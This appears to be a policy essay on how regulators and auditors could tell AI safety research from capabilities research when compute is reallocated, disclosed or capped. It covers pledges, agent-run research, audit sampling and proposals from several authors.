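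People who call the two kinds of research inseparable believe that safety research normally advances capabilities too. Suppose a company pledges to move 10 percentage points of its computing power from capability research to safety, and does so. The capability share falls from 50 to 40 percent, and the safety share rises from 5 to 15 percent. By Gan's square-root rule, capability research slows by about 11 percent. Now suppose, as an invented example, that half of all safety computing also serves as capability research. The effective capability share then falls only from 52.5 to 47.5 percent, and capability research slows by about 5 percent. If all safety computing serves both purposes, the pledge doesn't slow capability research at all.

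The pledge might still be worth making, because the company would do three times as much safety research. But anyone who supported it to slow AI down would get a much smaller slowdown than they expected. Nobody has measured the overlap for a whole company's safety research, and correlations between benchmarks don't measure it, because they compare finished models, not uses of computing power.

Gan also assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and enforce the chosen split, but acknowledges that this is hard. A cloud provider can see whether chips are training a model or answering questions, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Gan's model therefore describes what a good rule would be if regulators could already tell the two kinds of research apart.

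### When AI agents do the research

The difficulty may change as AI agents do more of the research. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research. According to a summary by IFP, an American think tank, their letter claims that the companies are close to fully automating this research. An agent that can run experiments on a model's honesty can usually also run experiments on its mathematical ability. If OpenAI's Superalignment team had built its automated alignment researcher, the company would have been able to use it for capabilities research by changing only its instructions.

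Using AI agents for research could make the distinction between safety and capabilities work easier to record. A human researcher may have an idea away from work, but an agent works from written instructions on the company's chips, and the company can keep its code and results. The company can then label each job instead of each employee. If a tenth of the jobs labelled "safety" were really capabilities research, an auditor who read 50 of them at random would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one, provided the records made the difference clear.

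The instructions given to an AI agent often won't show whether its work is meant for safety or capabilities. A manager who wants better proofs can tell an agent to find out why the model makes mistakes in long proofs "so that supervisors can anticipate them". The agent will run much the same experiments as if it had been told to improve the proofs, and an auditor will read a reasonable description of safety work. Amodei's examples of ordinary AI assistance include writing code that filters training data. A filter can remove weapons instructions for safety or badly written text to improve the model's capabilities, and most of the code could be the same.

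Even if nobody lies, Anthropic's newest model could still contribute to capabilities research during the 14-day wait. It could discover a better way to train models while working on a genuine safety project, and an older model could apply that discovery to capabilities the next day. Read literally, the promise covers what the new model works on, not how its results are used. Good records would help catch a company that labels a capabilities project as safety research, but they would help much less with research that serves both purposes.

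### The AI Futures Project's proposals

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the government set minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for safety research. Companies could use the rest for capabilities. The group wanted the safety research to be transparent if possible, which would let outsiders judge whether it was really safety research.

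Its later proposals include more checking. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research needs this, including a delay before a company uses a new model internally. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is monitoring.

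Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would then move computing power away from capabilities. They illustrate the change with two example disclosures:

| Use of computing power | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that guard against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
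| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities figures apparently include a point or two for customer traffic that the company also uses as training data, so even serving customers can be partly capabilities work.

An auditor enforcing a cap on capabilities research doesn't have to define safety, as they would to enforce a minimum for safety research. They can count all doubtful work as capabilities unless the company shows otherwise. The company will still want to call doubtful work "safety", as it would under a minimum, and the strict default could discourage useful safety research that also advances capabilities.

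In their full version, Dean and Larsen admit that simple record-keeping would fail against companies that tried hard to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with additional measures. They also devote a supplement to distinguishing capabilities research from other research, so the cap narrows the problem of definition but does not remove it.

#### The response to Amodei

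Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period as practice for a longer one. According to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

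Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's forecasting model separately and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement doesn't make them much more reliable.

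By comparison, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think even that would probably not prevent an AI takeover. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14 days more harshly, comparing Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

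Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about what a law should measure. Amodei wants thresholds that would block the training or use of more capable models unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a rule would require comparing progress in safety with progress in capability, and Lifland points out that risk assessment is too undeveloped to avoid contested decisions. He would rather limit the computing power used for AI research. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

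### Rules that avoid the label

A rule could judge each project by its expected effects on safety and capability instead of by its label. This suits a research director who has to choose between two projects. It suits a regulator less well, because the estimate would come from the people who want to do the project, who usually know the most about it. Even after ChatGPT's release, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much it had sped up AI differed severalfold, so a forecast made beforehand would be easy to dispute. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has also proposed a monthly ceiling on risk. This wouldn't depend on the safety label, but someone would have to estimate the risk credibly every month.

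A company could also publish a list of what it counted. Suppose it reports that 20 percent of its computing power went to safety: 8 points to helping people supervise AI, 6 to RLHF, 4 to robustness and 2 to interpretability. A reader who doesn't consider RLHF safety research can subtract it and get 14 percent. The company and the reader wouldn't have to agree on a definition, and the reader could check next year's list to see whether the share had grown because of new work or a new category. Companies may object that competitors could learn from a detailed list what they were working on, but broad categories like these would give away little.

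Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports going much further. It discusses the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", under which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and argues that open research would help people identify and stop dangerous work. Publishing everything now would hand each company's advances to its rivals, but this would be less of a problem under an agreement that already limited what they could all build.

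Governments could also limit capability directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of AI training. Inspectors can in principle measure how much computing a training run uses without asking what the run is for. But a limit on scale doesn't cover better methods, which produce more capable models with the same computing. The agreement would therefore also restrict dangerous AI research, and somebody would have to decide which research is dangerous.

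Some proposals mix the two approaches. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies give a quarter of their computing power to safety once their models score 205 on an index of AI capability. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169 points and cites a forecast that AI able to outperform top experts will score about 210. Anyone who can run the tests could tell when the commitment took effect, but they would still need to know what counts as safety to tell whether a company had kept it.
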